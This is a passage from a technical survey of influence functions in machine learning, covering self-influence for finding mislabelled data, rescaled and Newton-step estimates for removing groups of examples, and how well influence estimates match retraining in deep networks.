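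In the three-point regression, stopping training before it reaches the minimum changes which point has the most influence on the slope. At the minimum, the influences of $(3,6)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$ are 0.689, $-0.551$ and $-0.138$, so $(3,6)$ has the largest in magnitude. If training stops at a slope of 1.9, these influences become 0.193, $-0.771$ and $-0.193$, and $(3,6)$ ties with $(1,1)$ for the smallest.

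The argument also compares influence with a Newton step rather than with retraining. An ordinary optimiser that stops early may barely move along the flat directions in which a Newton step goes furthest. To handle negative curvature, Koh and Liang replace the risk near $\tilde\theta$ with a damped, convex quadratic, so the argument applies to that quadratic. Their network was probably fairly close to a minimum, since another 500,000 steps on the full training set reduced its training loss only from 0.14 to 0.12. The argument gives less support for using influence functions on a model stopped much earlier.

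### Tracing predictions to training data

Besides testing how accurately influence functions predicted the effect of removing individual training examples, Koh and Liang wanted to show what one could learn from them. They first compared two classifiers that gave the same correct answer for different reasons. Both distinguished photographs of dogs from those of fish, with 900 training images of each. One was a support vector machine with a radial basis function kernel, which compares images by their pixels. The other was Inception v3, a large image network, with every layer frozen except the last.

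For a test photograph of a fish that both models classified correctly, the kernel machine's influences closely followed pixel distance. Distant training images had almost no influence, while nearby fish mostly helped and nearby dogs mostly hurt. Pixel distance mattered much less for Inception. Its two most helpful images showed the distinctive markings of clownfish, and some of its most helpful images were of dogs. This comparison covers only one photograph. Freezing the lower layers also turned the network into a logistic regression on fixed features, so the influences cover the 1,800 dog and fish images but not the much larger data set from which Inception had learned those features.

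The second application was to find out why a model made a particular kind of error. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, with 127 features each, to predict whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. They removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, leaving four children, three of whom had been. The model then made the wrong prediction for many children in the test data.

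Influence revealed the problem, but the model's parameters did not, because 14 other features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The three who were readmitted made the prediction worse, and the fourth made it better. Applying the input formula also showed that the child marker was an important part of their influence. Much like the rainy deliveries, the four children had so much influence because few other records constrained the relevant parameter. However, the researchers knew the answer in advance, and a real mismatch may not involve such a small and distinctive group.

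The input formula also exposed a security problem, since small alterations to training images could make a model misclassify test images.

### Self-influence

The last application needs no test example. An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss,

$$-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

With a positive definite Hessian, an example's influence on its own loss is never positive, because giving the example more weight lowers that loss. Researchers therefore rank examples by the magnitude of this influence. Dividing the magnitude by $n$ gives the predicted rise in an example's loss if we remove it from the training data. A large value suggests that the model fits the example only because it was trained on it, and that the rest of the data support a different prediction. A wrong label often has this effect.

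Ranking by training loss is simpler, but it ignores how much the other examples constrain the model. In the restaurant's model with a rain supplement, a dry delivery and a rainy delivery that each took ten minutes longer than predicted have the same loss, 50, but their self-influences have sizes of 104 and 2,500 respectively. For squared error, the size of the self-influence is the squared residual multiplied by the leverage and by $n$, so when leverages are small, ranking by it gives almost the same order as Cook's distance. False alarms can arise because a correct record of an unusual event, such as a slow delivery in the rain, can score as high as an error.

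Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person who checks the emails in a given order and corrects any wrong label. Checking in order of self-influence found the flipped labels sooner than checking in order of training loss, and restored the filter's accuracy with fewer checks. Both worked better than checking at random. They repeated the test 40 times with different emails flipped, so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance. However, randomly flipped labels in a linear model are a relatively easy kind of label error to detect.

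Recent studies have confirmed that self-influence can also help find mislabelled images. Zhu and Cangelosi computed it on the original MNIST images, without adding any label errors, and judged 16 of the 20 highest-scoring images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. *DiffInf* (2026) changed 30% of the age labels on facial images at random and found that the wrong labels had much higher self-influence than the correct ones.

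How well self-influence finds wrong labels depends on the type of error, though. In *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025) compared self-influence with three scores based on influence over a validation set. They used TracIn, a related method that sums products of gradients over the course of training and doesn't use an inverse Hessian. Self-influence was the best of the four at finding labels changed uniformly at random. It did worse when fewer labels were wrong, and much worse when the errors were confined to one class.

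None of the four scores could find groups of images that came from a different data set. The network had learned to classify these images perfectly. The scores probably failed because similar images support one another, so removing any single one would change little.

### When the model has learned the wrong labels

Ranking examples by loss or by self-influence works only if a wrong label leaves some trace in the example's gradient. A deep network trained for long enough can fit wrong labels as well as right ones, and the trace then fades. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, measured this on CIFAR-10N, a set of small photographs labelled by people. On the noisiest version, in which 40% of the labels are wrong, their image model had fitted 99% of the wrong labels after 40 passes through the data.

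They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong label above a randomly chosen right one. Ranking the labels at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | Model used | AUC |
|---|---|---:|
| Self-influence | Final | 0.747 |
| Training loss | Final | 0.757 |
| TracIn | Five saved during training | 0.934 |
| Gradient pattern | Final | 0.965 |
| Training loss | Saved after two passes | 0.980 |

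Self-influence no longer outperformed training loss, and the loss from a much earlier model did much better than either. On nine text-classification tasks, self-influence averaged only 0.556. The researchers' own method, the gradient-pattern score, ignores the size of an example's gradient and measures whether the gradient's distribution over the parameters looks more typical of another class.

Self-influence in this study was TracIn with a single saved model, which is the squared length of the example's gradient. Including the inverse Hessian might recover some of the lost information, but Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025) included it in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* and still had poor results. They used the LiSSA series to estimate each training example's influence on a clean validation set. The AUC was between 0.60 and 0.66 on three versions of CIFAR-10N,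 and 0.57 on a similar data set with 100 classes.

Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to the last step of the calculation, which turns a change in parameters into a change in loss, and not to the inverse Hessian. TracIn, which estimates the parameter change differently, did about equally badly. This suggests they are right, but both estimates of the parameter change could be wrong. Their remedy raised the AUC to about 0.96 on CIFAR-10N, but it may have worked for a different reason. They first tune the model on the clean validation set, then score each training example by the size of its self-influence on the tuned model, using the Hessian of the validation data. A model tuned on clean labels has probably unlearned some of the wrong ones, so the gradients of those examples are large again. The success of the training loss after two passes also suggests that self-influence finds wrong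 labels best when the model has not yet fitted them.

### Biased labels

Labelling errors are often systematic, and researchers usually look for systematic errors by measuring influence on trusted examples instead of self-influence. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, relabelled 20% of the 9s in MNIST as 4s and trained a small network to separate the two digits. They averaged each training image's influence over the test images the network got wrong. A fixed threshold flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.40% of the others, even though they used only the diagonal of the Hessian.

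The method separated the two groups much less well on chest X-rays, where the researchers changed the labels on 20% of the scans positive for one condition. Three of the ten most harmful training scans for one misclassified patient had changed labels, which is more than expected by chance, but ten scans are a small sample. The researchers suggest that using only the network's last layer for the Hessian may have weakened the scores.

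Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied the same approach to a reward model, which learns from human choices between pairs of responses and then guides the training of a language model. In separate experiments, they altered some of the choices to favour longer responses or flattering ones. The AUC was 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for flattery bias, compared with about 0.6 for simpler scores such as the distance to the validation examples.

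They also searched the original data for a bias towards length. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful choices to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. The reviewers considered 38 of the 100 most harmful choices correct, so the scores are better for choosing what to check than for deleting data automatically.

These results depended on a validation set chosen to expose the bias. For length bias, Min and colleagues used pairs in which the better response was also short. Fifty pairs were enough, but when they drew the set from a different collection of responses, the AUC fell to 0.62.

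The quantity measured on the trusted examples also matters. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed exact effects for a logistic regression on images of clothing, so their results contained no approximation error. Ranking training examples by their effect on a query's loss gave a substantially different order from ranking them by their effect on its logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. In their experiments with mislabelled training data, the choice between loss and logit also affected how well influence scores found the errors.

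## Why the first-order estimate errs when examples or groups are removed

Removing an example changes its weight by a finite amount, and removing a quarter of the training data is a large change. We can isolate the error caused by the size of the change only in models that satisfy the derivation's other assumptions, such as linear regression and penalised logistic regression.

### Removing an outlier

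In the three-point regression, influence estimates the effect of removing $(3,6)$ less accurately than the effect of removing $(1,1)$, because $(3,6)$ lies farthest from the origin and pulls the slope up to 1.643. Without it, the line passes exactly through the other two points with a slope of 1, so the slope falls by 0.643. Influence predicts a fall of only 0.230.

As with $(1,1)$, the influence estimate uses the old Hessian, $14/3$, although removing the point changes it. Here the removed point contributes 3 of the $14/3$, leaving $5/3$, so the slope moves 2.8 times as far as predicted.

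Two other estimates do update the Hessian. Let $S$ be the set of removed examples, and let $g_i$ and $C_i$ be the gradient and the curvature of the loss on example $i$ at $\hat\theta$. The estimated changes in the parameters are

$$\Delta_{\text{influence}}=\frac1n H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i,$$

$$\Delta_{\text{Newton}}=\frac1n\Big(H-\frac1n\sum_{j\in S}C_j\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}g_i,$$

$$\Delta_{\text{rescaled}}=\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\Big(H-\frac1nC_i\Big)^{-1}g_i.$$

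The Newton step uses the Hessian of the remaining data and is exact when the loss is quadratic. For other losses, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so a single step ends slightly away from the new minimum. Pregibon observed in 1981 that the step was remarkably accurate when single observations were left out of a logistic regression. But each new group requires another matrix inverse, and the estimates for separate examples no longer add up to the estimate for the group.

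Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, proposed the third estimate, which takes a separate Newton step for each example and adds the results. It is particularly easy to compute for generalised linear models such as linear and logistic regression, whose predictions depend on the parameters only through a weighted sum of the inputs. For these models, each example's influence only needs to be divided by one minus its leverage,

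$$h_i=\frac{b_i}{n}\,x_i^{\top}H^{-1}x_i,$$

where $b_i$ is 1 for half the squared error and $\hat y_i(1-\hat y_i)$ for a logistic regression that predicts the probability $\hat y_i$. The leverage of $(3,6)$ is $9/14$. Dividing $-0.230$ by $5/14$ gives $-0.643$, the exact change in slope.

The correct slope does not guarantee the correct change in a query's loss. For the test point $(2,4)$, the estimates are:

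| Estimate | Change in slope | Change in test loss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Influence | −0.230 | +0.328 |
| Rescaled influence or Newton step | −0.643 | +0.918 |
| Refitting the line | −0.643 | +1.745 |

The remaining gap of 0.827 comes from the curvature of the test loss. Koh and colleagues recommend computing the loss at the estimated parameters instead of multiplying the parameter change by the loss's initial slope. This gives the exact answer with the rescaled estimate but only 0.433 with the influence estimate, because the parameters it estimates are still wrong.

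### When leverage matters

In a linear or logistic regression without a penalty, the leverages add up to the number of parameters $p$, so their average over $n$ examples is $p/n$. The correction is therefore negligible for most examples when there are far more examples than parameters. A penalty lowers the leverages, because its curvature remains after an example is removed.

Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the estimates on five two-class problems: sound recordings, cats and dogs, trucks and cars, dogs and fish, and spam. The logistic regressions had between 512 and 3,294 features and between 1,600 and 9,600 training examples. They removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the examples, some chosen at random and others chosen to be similar, and refitted the model each time. In nearly every comparison, the rescaled estimates were close to the true changes and to the Newton estimates, while the influence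 estimates were usually too small. The rescaled estimates were less accurate on the sound recordings.

Two further experiments varied the conditions that determine leverage. On film reviews with 512 features, the influence estimate was accurate with many reviews but grew less accurate with fewer. On the dog and fish images, which had more features than examples, it was accurate only with a strong penalty. The rescaled estimate remained accurate for most of the review counts and penalty strengths tested.

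Leverage also matters when someone searches for harmful data. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled copy of a test image to the truck and car data, then estimated how removing the copy would change the model's output for the test image. Influence tended to understate the effect, and the rescaled estimate was much closer. An engineer who ranks suspicious examples by influence could therefore rank an example too low if the model fits it mainly because nothing else in the data resembles it. The researchers do not expect the rescaled estimate to be a secure general defence against deliberate poisoning.

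### Removing two copies of the same point

Rescaling corrects for one example at a time, which is not enough when the removed examples are similar. Suppose the regression contains $(3,6)$ twice. The slope is then $41/23$, or 1.783, and removing both copies lowers it by 0.783 to 1.

| Estimate | Change in slope |
|---|---:|
| Sum of the two influences | −0.170 |
| Sum of the two rescaled influences | −0.280 |
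| One Newton step for both copies | −0.783 |

Each rescaled influence correctly predicts that removing one copy lowers the slope by 0.140. But removing the second copy lowers it by another 0.643, because no similar point is left to keep it up. Adding the two influences therefore predicts a fall of 0.280, when the actual fall is 0.783.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, give a general formula for linear regression. If $c$ identical examples each have leverage $h$, removing all of them has

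$$\frac{c(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times the effect of removing one. In the example, with $c=2$ and $h=9/23$, the ratio is 5.6. It grows without limit as $h$ approaches $1/c$.

### Groups in real data

Koh and colleagues expected influence estimates for groups to have large errors, and tried to produce them. They fitted penalised logistic regressions to five data sets and removed groups of examples, about 1,700 for most of the data sets. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the examples. Some groups were random, while others shared a feature value, formed a cluster or had a large combined influence on one test point.

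The summed influences ranked the groups surprisingly well, with a rank correlation of between 0.89 and 0.99 with the actual effects of retraining on test predictions, test loss and the loss on the removed examples. But the absolute errors were often large, and influence usually underestimated the size of the effect. Test loss was an exception when the removal lowered it, because the neglected curvature of the loss then counteracts the usual underestimate, as it did for $(1,1)$.

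Naturally occurring groups gave similar results. One data set contained sentences about chemicals and diseases, labelled by 28 automatic rules. The estimated effect of removing a rule's sentences correlated almost perfectly with the actual effect. Rules that labelled more sentences had more influence, but more accurate rules did not. In a set of 392,702 sentence pairs, the estimated and actual effects of each crowdworker's contribution had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.86. The number of pairs a worker wrote did not predict their influence. The crowdworker results come from a simple classifier with an accuracy of 50.4% on a three-way task, so the workers' influence might differ in a better model.

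Koh and colleagues traced most of the error to the use of the old Hessian, computed before the examples are removed. They divided the difference between influence and retraining into the error of a Newton step and the gap between that step and influence. The Newton error was very small on most of their data sets. When the loss is convex, removing examples can only reduce curvature, so influence tends to underestimate the effect of removing a group. By the same reasoning, it tends to overestimate the effect of adding one.

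It is harder to explain why the rankings were so good. Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest that every removed group needed about the same correction factor, which would make influence too small by a constant proportion and leave the ranking unchanged. In their results on the cat and dog data, however, different ways of choosing groups needed such different corrections that influence sometimes put the groups in the wrong order.

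Koh and colleagues had already shown that good rankings are not guaranteed. They generated 120 points with 60 features and picked the pairs of points for which influence and the Newton step moved the parameters in the most different directions. They then constructed a test input for which the two estimates were nearly uncorrelated across these pairs, and for some pairs had opposite signs. Rescaling a group's influence cannot correct a difference in direction. Because the pairs and the test input were chosen deliberately, the example shows that such failures can happen but not that they are common.

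### How the error grows with the size of the group

Rubinstein and Hopkins prove a bound on the gap between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step. For a group of $k$ examples and a convex loss, it is

$$\left|\nabla f^{\top}(\Delta_{\text{Newton}}-\Delta_{\text{rescaled}})\right|\le k^2\,\eta\,(1+2C_R)(\gamma+C_RC_\ell\,\delta),$$

provided that $k\le 1/(2\delta C_R)$. Each constant measures something after adjusting for the inverse Hessian:

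- $C_R$ limits the leverage of any single example, which can be at most $1-1/C_R$, and $C_\ell$ limits the length of its gradient.
- $\delta$ and $\gamma$ limit how much one example's curvature overlaps with another example's curvature and gradient.
- $\eta$ limits how much the gradient of the downstream objective overlaps with any example's curvature.

Adding separate corrections works well when the overlap constants $\delta$ and $\gamma$ are small. They are small in high dimensions because unrelated examples tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions. For linear regression on random data, with $n$ somewhat larger than $p$, the researchers estimate that the two methods agree closely as long as $k$ is far below $n/\sqrt p$. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 features, that means far fewer than 200 removals. An earlier guarantee for influence, from Giordano and colleagues, requires $k$ to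 be below about $n/p^2$ in the same setting, which is less than one removal in this example.

Duplicates violate the condition on overlap. For the two copies of $(3,6)$, $\delta$ is $9/23$ and $C_R$ is $23/14$, so $k$ could be at most 0.78 and the theorem does not cover removing both. The theorem also compares the rescaled estimate with the Newton step, not with retraining, so it is useful only where the Newton step is accurate.

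*On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, provides such a guarantee. Earlier proofs required the risk to be strongly convex everywhere. Logistic regression meets this requirement only with a penalty, and the penalties people use are so weak that the resulting bounds are nearly meaningless. The new proof requires strong convexity only near the end of the Newton step, and a Hessian that changes slowly along the step.

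They then work out how the errors grow in a logistic regression with random Gaussian features, when both $k$ and $p$ are far below $\sqrt n$. For a random group, the parameters move by a distance of order $\sqrt{kp}/n$. Dividing the paper's error rates by this distance gives relative errors of roughly

$$\frac{k+p}{n}\ \text{ for influence}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sqrt{kp}}{n}\ \text{ for the Newton step},$$

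ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If ten examples are removed from a model with 1,000 parameters, the Newton step is therefore about ten times as accurate. For the worst possible group, its advantage in this analysis disappears once $k$ is much larger than $p$.

The term $p/n$ in the influence error is the average leverage, which rescaling corrects. The other term, $k/n$, is the fraction of the data removed. Removing a random 30% of the data removes about 30% of the curvature in every direction, so the parameters move about $1/0.7$, or 1.43, times as far as influence predicts. Rescaling does not correct this, because each rescaled term accounts for the loss of only one example.

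The remedy is to multiply the rescaled estimate by $n/(n-k)$ as well. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this by removing random groups from 65,536 synthetic examples and from the film reviews. The doubly rescaled estimate and the Newton step were substantially more accurate than the influence estimate or the singly rescaled one, especially for large groups. The extra factor is the same for all groups of a given size, so it can't correct for the overlap within a particular group. For the two copies of $(3,6)$, it doubles the estimate to $-0.559$, still well short of $-0.783$.

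### Second-order corrections

Another approach is to keep more terms of the expansion that influence cuts short. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, add the next term in the change of weight. They also keep the total weight constant, so the remaining examples gain the weight that the group loses. If $q$ is the fraction removed, the first-order change becomes

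$$\Delta_1=\frac{1}{1-q}\,\Delta_{\text{influence}},$$

which already contains the factor $n/(n-k)$. For removal, their expansion then gives

$$\Delta\approx\Delta_1-\frac{q}{1-q}\left(I-H^{-1}\bar C_S\right)\Delta_1,$$

where $\bar C_S$ is the average curvature of the removed examples. For a large random group, this average is close to $H$ and the second term almost vanishes. It matters when the group is unusual. Removing $(3,6)$ from the three-point regression gives $-0.344$ at first order and $-0.504$ at second order, compared with the true $-0.643$.

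The derivation assumes that the third derivatives of the loss are small. In a logistic regression on MNIST with half the training images removed, adding the second-order term improved the estimate's correlation with retraining by more than 55%. Basu and colleagues did not get good estimates for groups in deep networks, with or without this term.

The expansion converges slowly when leverage is high. For a single example in linear regression, with the other weights unchanged, the correction factor is

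$$\frac{1}{1-h}=1+h+h^2+\cdots.$$

The first-order influence estimate keeps only the leading term, 1, and each higher order adds one more term, as Hu and colleagues show in a more general form. For $(3,6)$, the first two terms sum to 1.64, but the full factor is 2.8.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* leaves the parameter estimate alone and adds the curvature of the downstream objective. If $H_f$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$, the predicted effect of removing a group is

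$$\Delta f\approx\nabla f^{\top}\Delta_{\text{influence}}+\frac12\,\Delta_{\text{influence}}^{\top}H_f\,\Delta_{\text{influence}}.$$

Since $\Delta_{\text{influence}}$ is a sum over the group, the last term contains a product for every pair of examples. The product is positive if the two examples change the parameters in similar directions, as measured by $H_f$, and negative if they change them in opposing directions. In logistic regression, two examples with similar inputs have a positive product if their labels agree and a negative one if their labels differ. Adding both to the training data therefore brings diminishing returns if they share a label and an extra benefit if they do not.

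The estimate tracked the effects of retraining substantially better than ordinary influence did on six combinations of data set and model, from logistic regression to a small image network. But it corrects only one of the two errors in the outlier example. For the test point $(2,4)$, it raises the predicted change in loss from 0.328 to 0.433, while the true change is 1.745. If the downstream objective is linear in the parameters, such as the prediction of a linear regression, $H_f$ is zero and the estimate makes no correction, however many duplicates the group contains.

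The pairwise term also helps to choose new training data. Taking the examples with the best individual scores tends to collect near-duplicates, so the researchers add examples one at a time and penalise overlap with those already chosen. When they selected instruction data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, this method beat earlier ones on five of seven tasks, while standard influence-based selection did worse than choosing at random. Better selection is only indirect evidence that the predicted effects are accurate.

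A group's summed influence also doesn't show how its members differ. A sum near zero could mean that each member has little effect, or that large positive and negative effects cancel. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, measure this variation as half the variance of the members' influence scores. In three models, the summed influence tended to have larger errors for groups with more variation.

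Their correction divides a group into clusters, computes each cluster's influence, and finds a multiplier for each that accounts for the removed curvature. With a single cluster, it can only rescale the group's total influence. That is enough in the one-parameter regression, where a multiplier of 4.6 gives the exact effect of removing both copies of $(3,6)$. In models with many parameters, the direction of the estimate may also need to change, which separate multipliers allow.

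For a logistic regression on the dog and fish images, with 30% of the data removed, using two clusters instead of one raised the median $R^2$ from 0.891 to 0.945. The gain was smaller for an image network with 1% removed, from 0.965 to 0.975. Unlike a rank correlation, $R^2$ also falls when the predicted effects are the wrong size. All the removed groups were random, so the experiments did not test groups of near-duplicates. The estimates were compared with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which penalises changes in the model's predictions and parameters, rather than with retraining.

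### Searching for the most influential group

An economist may want to know whether dropping a few records would overturn a study's conclusion, which means finding the $k$ examples whose removal changes the result most. Trying every group of $k$ examples is infeasible for all but the smallest problems, so the usual shortcut is to compute each example's influence and take the $k$ largest.

Hu and colleagues prove that this method can fail even in linear regression. It can miss the single most influential example if that example has high leverage. Using the exact effect of each removal instead of the influence estimate fixes this, but still ignores interactions between examples. The effect of removing several examples together can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects, as with duplicates, or smaller than the effect of removing just one of them.

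Both can happen with five points. A line with an intercept, fitted to $(-2,1)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(2,-5)$, predicts $-0.8$ at $x=0$. The goal is to find the two points whose removal raises this prediction most. The three largest increases from removing a single point are $0.90$ for $(2,-5)$, $0.30$ for $(-2,1)$ and $0.11$ for $(-1,0)$.

| Points removed | Sum of separate effects | Actual effect |
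|---|---:|---:|
| $(2,-5)$ and $(-2,1)$ | +1.20 | +0.80 |
| $(2,-5)$ and $(-1,0)$ | +1.01 | +1.01 |
| $(-2,1)$ and $(-1,0)$ | +0.41 | +1.63 |

The two points with the largest separate effects form the first pair, but removing both raises the prediction by less than removing $(2,-5)$ alone. The line originally passes above $(-2,1)$, so removing that point raises the prediction. Once $(2,-5)$ is gone, the line passes below $(-2,1)$, so removing $(-2,1)$ as well lowers the prediction. The third pair raises the prediction most, although its separate effects have the smallest sum.

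Hu and colleagues recommend an adaptive search, which repeatedly removes the most influential example and recalculates all the effects on the remaining data. This improved the results on real data sets, including some with nonlinear networks, but it requires new calculations after every removal. In the five-point example, the search removes $(2,-5)$ and then $(-1,0)$, for a rise of 1.01. It avoids the pair whose effects partly cancel but still misses the best pair, because neither point in the best pair has the largest effect at the start.

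## How well influence estimates match retraining in deep networks

Deep networks rarely meet the conditions that let us trace the errors of influence estimates in linear and logistic regression. In one of the few early tests of whether the estimates still work in deep networks, Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between the estimates and retraining on a small convolutional network. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, ran the same kind of test on increasingly large networks, up to an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters. Many of their results were much worse, and the paper shaped the later debate. The study is now dated because its networks are small by current standards and solvers for the inverse Hessian have improved.

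### From Iris to ImageNet

One study first tested influence estimates on Iris, a data set of 150 flowers with four measurements each. A network for this task can be small enough that its exact Hessian is easy to invert. The researchers picked the test flower with the highest loss, then removed the most influential training flowers one at a time, retraining from the trained parameters each time. With weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.97. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they also had to add damping, and the correlation was 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

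For MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used two test images per network as queries, the one with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They then retrained without each of the 40 most influential training images in turn. The table gives the Pearson correlations, with the networks ordered roughly from shallow to deep.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | MNIST, highest loss, no decay | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss, no decay |
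|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small network | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.41 | – | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| VGG13 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| VGG14 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

In the first column, the correlation falls from 0.95 for a network of 2,600 parameters to 0.24 for ResNet-50, which supports the paper's title. The rest of the table is less consistent. For the median-loss query on MNIST, the correlation drops between the small network and LeNet, but it is no lower for the deeper networks than for LeNet. Most correlations are higher on CIFAR-10, although it is the harder task. Three of the five networks there also had higher correlations without weight decay, the opposite of the result on Iris. Each correlation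 comes from one query and 40 training images, which gives a low correlation a standard error of about 0.15, so only the large differences are informative.

Even for the small network, the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on which high-loss test image was the query. The correlations fell sharply when Basu and colleagues used 100 training images from the 30th percentile of influence scores instead of the 100 most influential. Some of this drop is expected, because these images have similar scores and small errors can change their order. Still, good results on top-ranked examples do not carry over to ordinary ones.

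Influence estimates matched retraining least well on the larger data sets. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the Pearson correlation over several queries was 0.15, compared with 0.91 for the small network on MNIST. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlation was below 0.15 for both queries tested, a kit fox and a Gila monster.

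### Which causes the experiments separate

Basu and colleagues suggest several causes for the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining. Retraining may reach a different minimum, strong curvature may make the linear estimate inaccurate, the approximate inverse may be inaccurate, and the loss around the trained parameters may have a different shape in each architecture. They also blame overparameterisation, which means having far more parameters than the task needs.

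Solver error is the only source of error that was tested in isolation. Replacing the exact inverse with the stochastic series on the same Iris networks lowered the rank correlation only slightly, though by more in deeper networks, so the solver was not the main problem on Iris. The large networks were tested only with the series, and the gains that Wang and colleagues later got from a better solver suggest that the series produces serious errors in those networks.

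The evidence that high curvature makes the estimates worse is weaker. As the Iris networks got deeper, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose and the estimates got worse, but many other things change with depth. In one comparison, raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and improved the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.72. However, weight decay also adds a constant to the curvature in every direction, which stabilises the inverse Hessian, and it keeps the retrained model closer to the original. Either effect could explain the improvement. The largest eigenvalue is also an unlikely cause because the inverse Hessian gives the least weight to the directions with the highest curvature.

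The width experiment kept the number of layers fixed, so it shows that depth is not the only factor. It does not separate the effect of the number of parameters from the effect of the flat directions that extra parameters create. Basu and colleagues attribute the better scores on CIFAR-10 to networks of similar depth being less overparameterised there. Since the two data sets are about the same size, this explanation requires CIFAR-10 to be harder to fit, which they did not test. Bae and colleagues later attributed much of the mismatch to the fact that damped influence estimates approximate a different quantity from the effect of retraining.

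### How reliable is the yardstick?

All these correlations compare an estimate with a retrained model, which can itself be a poor guide to the effect of removing an example. On ImageNet, retraining meant two more epochs from the trained parameters, about 5% of the original training time. Basu and colleagues also trained for two more epochs on all the data. The loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. The fall must have been on the kit fox, whose loss started at 2.634, because the Gila monster's started at only 0.081. Removing one image out of 1.2 million could hardly change the loss by that much.

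A drift shared by every retrained model would not affect the correlation, but variation between runs would, and Basu and colleagues saw a lot of it. Their model was not unusually far from convergence, since its gradient norm was 20.2, compared with 15.9 for a standard pre-trained ResNet-50. We therefore can't judge how good the influence estimates were from the low ImageNet correlations. Basu and colleagues drew a similar conclusion and suggested removing groups of examples instead.

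K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested whether the retraining effects used to judge influence estimates are themselves reproducible. They trained small convolutional networks on about 1,000 images, either MNIST digits (0 or 1) or handwritten letters (A or B), and measured the leave-one-out effects of the training images on 200 test images. When they repeated this with different initial parameters, the two sets of effects had an average correlation of 0.04 for the digits and 0.01 for the letters. Changing only the order of the data, or only the batch size, gave correlations of 0.15 or less.

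These networks were at least 95% accurate, so most test losses were probably too small for removing a single example to change them much. Larger effects might be easier to reproduce. Even so, the result limits what a validation experiment of this kind can show. If two noisy measurements of the same effects have a correlation of $r$, a perfect prediction of the underlying effects can only reach a correlation of about $\sqrt r$ with either of them. In a second experiment on the digits, K and Søgaard varied both the initial parameters and the data order and found $r=0.24$, so a perfect method would score about 0.49. Averaging the effects over 20 models raised $r$ to 0.60 and the maximum score to 0.77. Averaging did not help for the letters, where $r$ stayed near zero.

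The influence estimates were no more stable. Their correlation between runs was close to zero on both data sets, even with an exact inverse of the damped Hessian and after averaging over 20 models. Small changes in the damping also altered them a great deal. Basu and colleagues found that the match with retraining varied little between initialisations for two small networks on MNIST, but they measured something different. They retrained each model from its own trained parameters, and influence may predict that local change well for every model even if the influential examples differ from one model to another. That may be enough for understanding one particular model, but it is not enough for cleaning a data set before training the next one.

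K and Søgaard concluded that leave-one-out effects are not a gold standard and proposed a test with a known answer. They added a small pattern to some training images of one class and relabelled them as the other, so that the network learned to associate the pattern with the wrong class. A good method should then give these images high influence on test images with the same pattern. When they averaged over 20 models, all the methods they tried passed on the digits, but influence functions failed on the letters. The test avoids the noise of single removals, but a method could pass it by recognising a conspicuous shared feature and still badly mispredict the effect of removing any one image.

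### A second look at the Iris result

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network. They found that weight decay still helped, but that width and depth had no significant effect on the rank correlation. They suggested that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions.

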